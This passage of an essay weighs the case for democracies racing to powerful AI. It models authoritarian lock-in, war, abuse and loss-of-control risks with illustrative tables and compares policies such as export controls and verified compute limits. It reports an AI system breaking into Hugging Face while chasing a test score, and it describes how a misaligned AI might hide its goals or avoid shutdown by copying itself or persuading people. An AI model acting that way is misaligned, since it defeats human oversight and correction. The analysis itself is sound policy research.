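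A leader who fears that AI has located his missiles may feel he has to launch within minutes of a warning, whereas one who is confident they would survive an attack can wait to find out whether the warning is real. A race would also bring military AI into service sooner, which leaves less time for decisions and makes it more tempting to hand some of them to machines. Several countries have promised that people will remain in charge of nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this, especially a weaker one that was losing ground. The Soviet Union's automatic retaliation system is a precedent.

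AI might make calmer decisions than frightened people, but the strategist Kenneth Payne, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, suggests that it could also make worse ones. In the Cuban missile crisis, a machine that assumed a perfectly rational opponent might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. An adversary might also be able to trick such a system, as people already trick frontier models.

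Some automation will come even without a race, and racing to build better chatbots or research assistants does not by itself put AI in charge of missiles. The push for a lead adds to this danger mainly when governments seek military superiority, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner recommend.

### Taiwan

Aschenbrenner compares the concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan to a hypothetical 1960 in which most of the world's uranium was in Berlin. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

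The race gives China a motive to blockade Taiwan that is separate from its old claim to the island. If export controls had already cut Chinese AI companies off from the best chips, stopping Taiwan's exports would hurt American companies more, and the better the controls worked, the less China would have to lose from a blockade. A Chinese government that thought it was losing the race could therefore use one to slow its rival without attacking American territory. However, a blockade would do enormous damage to China's trade and could easily bring in the American navy. The motive would also weaken as other countries built their own chip factories, which the United States can encourage without racing to superintelligence.

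### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference, such as hacking a training run to spoil it, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. Since every government would know this, none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already more or less in this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

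This doesn't require a treaty or trust, and Carlsmith sees it as a serious advantage that it could grow out of existing rivalries. But he considers it dangerously unstable, partly because it works only while countries can't defend their projects against sabotage. The country ahead in AI would probably also be better at finding and fixing weaknesses in its own networks. Its rival would know that sabotage was getting harder each month, and would have a reason to strike early.

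Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after a nuclear attack that everybody can see. Under MAIM, it has to attack first, based on what it believes is happening inside a rival's computers. It may start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it acts too readily, but if it waits for proof, the intelligence explosion may be over before it attacks.

Sabotage might also fail to stop a determined project. Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough, and cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's critique, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". If each attack set a project back by three months and the saboteurs managed two attacks a year, the project would still move forward at half its normal speed, and its owners would learn how to protect it. Bombing would cause a longer delay, but the victim would be a nuclear power, and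 its leaders might not believe that the attack would stop at data centres.

Delay could still help if the two governments used it to negotiate, and even an uncertain threat of sabotage might make a government hesitate to start a crash programme. But MAIM fits poorly with the plan for a democratic lead, because the more openly the United States pursued the two-year advantage that Aschenbrenner wants for the sake of safety, the more reason China would have to sabotage the American effort.

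## Weighing less authoritarian risk against more risk of other kinds

Premise 6, that pushing for a democratic lead lowers the total risk, amounts to an inequality. Racing is worthwhile only if

ΔL × b(L) > ΔX × b(X) + ΔW × b(W) + ΔM × b(M)

where

- ΔL is the number of percentage points by which racing lowers the risk of global authoritarian lock-in
- ΔX, ΔW and ΔM are the numbers of points by which it raises the risks of loss of control, of a major war and of abuse by a democratic winner
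- b(L), b(X), b(W) and b(M) measure how bad each of these outcomes would be, on a common scale

Every change is relative to some alternative, such as ordinary commercial development without racing. If racing lowered one of the three risks on the right, that term would be negative and count in favour of racing.

The risk of lock-in is itself a product of four probabilities, L = C × A × D × U:

- C is the probability that people keep control of AI.
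- A is the probability that an autocracy is first to powerful AI, given that people keep control.
- D is the probability that being first is decisive.
- U is the probability that an autocracy with a decisive advantage makes its rule permanent and imposes its terms on the world.

A stands for premise 1, D for premise 2, and U for premises 3 and 4. The risk of abuse by a democratic winner is M = C × (1 − A) × D × V, where V is the probability that a democracy with a decisive advantage would do much the same. Premise 5 is the claim that V is well below U. The risk of loss of control is 1 − C.

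C belongs in the product because a dictator cannot rule through machines that disobey him. Different estimates of C also explain some disagreements about authoritarian risk. Suppose two people agree that there is a 10 percent chance of permanent authoritarian rule if people keep control of AI. One puts the probability of keeping control at 0.9, and so the overall risk at 9 percent. The other puts the probability of control at 0.3, and so the overall risk at 3 percent. They disagree only about alignment, so evidence about China's intentions would not resolve their disagreement.

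### A worked example

The numbers are illustrative. Suppose racing cuts the chance that an autocracy is first from 0.30 to 0.15, and the chance that people keep control from 0.90 to 0.85. Being first gives a decisive advantage with probability 0.4. An autocracy with that advantage would abuse it with probability 0.7, and a democracy with probability 0.2. The calculation leaves out war for now and treats the other outcomes as equally bad. Without racing, the risk of autocratic lock-in is 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 7.6 percent.

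| Risk, in percent | Without racing | With racing |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic lock-in | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Abuse by a democratic winner | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Loss of control | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Total | 22.6 | 24.4 |

Racing lowers the risk of autocratic lock-in by about 4 points but adds most of a point to the risk of abuse by a democracy, because a democracy is more likely to win. Together, these two risks fall by about 3.25 points, but the risk of losing control of AI rises by 5, so racing increases the total risk. About half a point of the 3.25 isn't an improvement, because it comes from cases in which people lose control of an AI that someone would otherwise have used for tyranny.

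If the probability that being first is decisive rises from 0.4 to about 0.62, racing breaks even. But if loss of control is twice as bad as lock-in, racing never breaks even, because the 5 points of loss-of-control risk count as 10, and the net gain would be only about 8 points even if being first were certain to be decisive.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each entry gives the new value and then how many points racing adds to the total risk, so a minus sign means racing is worthwhile. In the original example, the figure is +1.8.

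| Assumption, with its original value | Less favourable to racing | More favourable to racing |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy first if democracies don't race (0.30) | 0.20: +3.6 | 0.60: −3.7 |
| Being first is decisive (0.4) | 0.2: +3.4 | 0.8: −1.5 |
| An autocratic winner abuses its advantage (0.7) | 0.3: +4.0 | 1.0: 0.0 |
| A democratic winner abuses its advantage (0.2) | 0.4: +2.5 | 0: +1.0 |
| People keep control if democracies race (0.85) | 0.75: +10.7 | 0.93: −5.4 |
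| Badness of loss of control relative to lock-in (1) | 2: +6.8 | 0.5: −0.8 |

Racing comes out worse in this example even if a democratic winner is certain to behave well, and it only breaks even when an autocratic winner is certain to behave badly. But Aschenbrenner and Anthropic hope that a lead would make developers more careful, and if that raised the chance of keeping control from 0.90 to 0.93, racing would come out well ahead. Racing also breaks even when it lowers that chance by 3 percentage points instead of 5. Nobody can estimate the risk of losing control precisely enough to tell a 3-point drop from a 5-point drop, so a confident verdict either way needs a much larger difference than the one in this example.

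Changing one number at a time can also mislead, because the premises are connected. A fast intelligence explosion would make being first more decisive, but it would also leave less time to notice that an AI was misaligned. Suppose the probability that being first is decisive is 0.8, and racing cuts the chance of keeping control from 0.80 to 0.70. Racing then raises the total risk by 3 points, although 0.8 was enough to justify racing under the original figures for control. A proponent who uses an intelligence explosion to support premise 2 also has to accept its effect on C.

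These figures exclude repression inside an autocracy that comes second. That danger may be larger than any in the table, but if it is equally likely with and without racing, it does not affect the comparison.

The inequality also leaves out the benefits of getting powerful AI sooner, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list among the arguments for racing. Carlsmith puts the death rate at 0.75 percent a year, so even if powerful AI prevented every death, getting it a year earlier would offset only about 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk for people now alive. That would narrow the gap in the example but not close it.

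### Whether permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction

Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. Two outcomes can both fit this definition and still differ greatly in how bad they are. The fact that human extinction and a permanent world tyranny both fit it is a common reason for treating them as equally bad, but not a sufficient one.

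For someone who cares mainly about the long-run future, how bad a tyranny is depends largely on whether it would ever end. Extinction is permanent, but even a regime that AI had made very stable might fall after a few centuries. Suppose only one lock-in in three were permanent, and the others did little damage compared with the loss of the whole future. An average lock-in would then be about a third as bad as extinction, and the net gain of 3.25 points in the example would be worth only as much as cutting extinction risk by about 1 point.

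Someone who cares only about people alive today may also think extinction is worse. Most people who live under dictatorships want to go on living, and extinction would kill them. The exception is a regime so cruel that its subjects would be better off dead. AI could make such a regime easier to run, because machine guards would never feel pity or get tired. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering could reasonably fear such a regime more than extinction.

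However, loss of control need not mean extinction. Rendall and colleagues explain that the main worry is that a superintelligence would harm people as a by-product of pursuing other goals, for instance by using up resources they need, rather than out of hatred. Whether anyone survived, and in what conditions, would depend on those goals.

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by a person using AI. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it far more closely than any society watches its members. A person willing to take over the world is also more likely than most to be vengeful or sadistic. An AI capable of a takeover would probably make fewer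 disastrous mistakes afterwards than a person would.

Davidson also gives reasons why an AI seizing power could be worse than a human doing so. If an AI seized power, its training must have failed in at least one important respect, and its values could be much stranger than any human's. Future models may also get most of their training from automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness. Such an AI might fill the future with well-organised activity that is worth nothing to anyone. A human dictator with complete security and unlimited wealth might have little reason to mistreat people.

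In a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation than an AI takeover.

Davidson's optimism rests largely on the honesty and patience of current models, which are weak evidence about a model that has just overthrown every government. His point about the kind of person who seizes power is more convincing, but it applies to a coup in Washington as much as to one in Beijing, so it makes abuse by a democratic winner look worse too. In the worked example, racing is worthwhile if loss of control is less than about 0.65 times as bad as either kind of tyranny. A reader whom Davidson persuades therefore has more reason to race, though the essay does not argue for racing.

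People can recover from some losses of control. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and both companies were soon operating normally again. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks later failures will be different. In July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said that the model involved was apparently aiming only for a high score on a test, whereas an AI that managed a company or an army would have goals stretching over years and, if misaligned, might hide it until nobody could stop it. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to avoid being switched off, and could do so by copying itself across the internet or persuading people to leave it on.

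Humanity would be more likely to recover from war than from the other catastrophes. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future may therefore give b(W) a low value. But a nuclear war between the United States and China could kill hundreds of millions of people alive today, so anyone who cares about them can't do the same.

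### Published estimates

Few people have published probabilities for both kinds of risk, and the estimates that exist describe different events over different periods. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), written long before modern AI, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed at a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Ord, in 2020, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a century at 1 in 10. Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going very badly with AI, a figure that doesn't separate tyranny from loss of control. In the summer of 2026, Drake Thomas put the chance of outcomes roughly as bad as extinction at about 40 percent.

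Estimates that depend on policy are more useful here, because the inequality is about changes in risk. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover in five situations, which differ in how much political will there is to deal with misalignment. In the best situation, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work, and Greenblatt puts the risk at 7 percent. In the second, the US government secures one to three years. In the third, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work. In the fourth, a small team within a company gets a little compute for safety work. In the worst, there is even less will, and Greenblatt puts the risk at 75 percent.

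In July 2026, Kokotajlo thought loss of control was more likely than not if companies kept racing. Even with the verified agreement between the United States and China that he recommends, he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent. His team gave such an agreement, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance.

These estimates are personal judgments, and people who spend their careers on AI risk probably give higher numbers than most. But they show how much the case for racing changes if policy has a large effect on the chance of keeping control. In the worked example, racing can't be worthwhile if it adds more than about 6 percentage points to the chance of losing control, even if it makes an autocratic victory impossible. Greenblatt's estimates for the best and worst situations are 68 points apart. If even a tenth of that difference depended on whether democracies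 raced, racing would not be worthwhile.

Greenblatt's figures also give proponents some support, because they imply that a lead of months or years is very valuable if the developer uses it to work on safety. They don't support using a lead only to stay ahead.

### Racing compared with other policies

There are other options besides racing and ordinary commercial development. The next table applies the same formulas to several policies, again with illustrative numbers. It keeps the chance of abuse at 0.7 for an autocracy and 0.2 for a democracy, treats all outcomes as equally bad, and leaves out war.

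| Policy | People keep control | Autocracy first | Being first is decisive | Total risk, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial development | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 22.6 |
| Full racing | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 24.4 |
| Export controls without acceleration | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 20.8 |
| A lead spent on safety | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 18.2 |
| Negotiated limits that hold | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
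| Negotiated limits that China secretly breaks | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 32.0 |

The case for **full racing** depends on all six premises. It appeals most to someone who thinks that an autocracy would otherwise probably win, that being first is decisive, and that moving faster would reduce control over AI only slightly.

**Export controls without acceleration** depend only on premise 1 and on compute mattering enough for a chip shortage to slow China down. Because they don't speed up research in democratic countries, they can lower the risk of an autocratic victory without raising the risk of losing control of AI. They can also limit repression inside China whoever is first, so part of the case for them holds even if premise 2 is false. Their main drawbacks, which the table doesn't cover, are greater mistrust and a stronger Chinese motive to blockade Taiwan.

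**A lead spent on safety** depends on premise 5, because a democracy still ends up with whatever advantage there is. It also requires a long enough lead and a leader willing to give it up. Kokotajlo thinks this option allows too little time, since Washington would accept only a few months' delay for fear of losing to China. He expects alignment to take more than a year, because developers may have to stop several times and redo training runs, and because some failures stay hidden until it is too late to fix them.

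A failed attempt to build such a lead could also turn into an ordinary race. In the table, trying for the lead beats export controls alone only if the chance of success is above about 57 percent. Kokotajlo describes a more aggressive variant in which the United States also sabotages Chinese AI projects to make its lead last longer, which would raise the risk of war.

**Negotiated limits** are the only option here that doesn't need premise 5, because they are meant to keep any country from gaining a decisive advantage. The most detailed proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), which the group calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They ban rapid intelligence explosions and publish what happens in the data centres that train AI, while the data centres that serve customers stay private.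 Companies in several countries can then catch up, so no government or firm is far ahead. Kokotajlo believes that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other, and that monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new one.

The plan could fail in ways that resemble what it is supposed to prevent. As better algorithms reduced the computing power AI needs, governments might have to monitor more and more privately owned machines to enforce the limits, and that surveillance would be useful to a dictator. The agreement could also collapse after years of building data centres, leaving both sides to race with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute as before.

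How confident a government must be that limits would hold depends on what it would do otherwise. Using the numbers in the table, limits need at least a 38 percent chance of holding to be better than full racing, 55 percent to be better than export controls alone, and 68 percent to be better than a successfully used lead. These thresholds apply once both sides have signed an agreement, while his team's 5 to 20 percent is the chance of getting one. A government can keep its chip controls during the talks and fall back on them if the talks fail, so a low chance of success is not a good reason to avoid negotiating.

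Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects this to slow China too, because much of Chinese progress builds on American work, though nobody knows how fast Chinese labs would advance without it.

*AI 2040* proposes making progress reversible in case the agreement collapses. Each side could destroy the compute the other had added since the deal, either with kill switches or by bombing new data centres built in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada, so neither would have to bomb a nuclear power. If this cut the total risk after a broken agreement from 32 to 25 percent, limits would need only about a 51 percent chance of holding, instead of 68, to be better than a lead used for safety.
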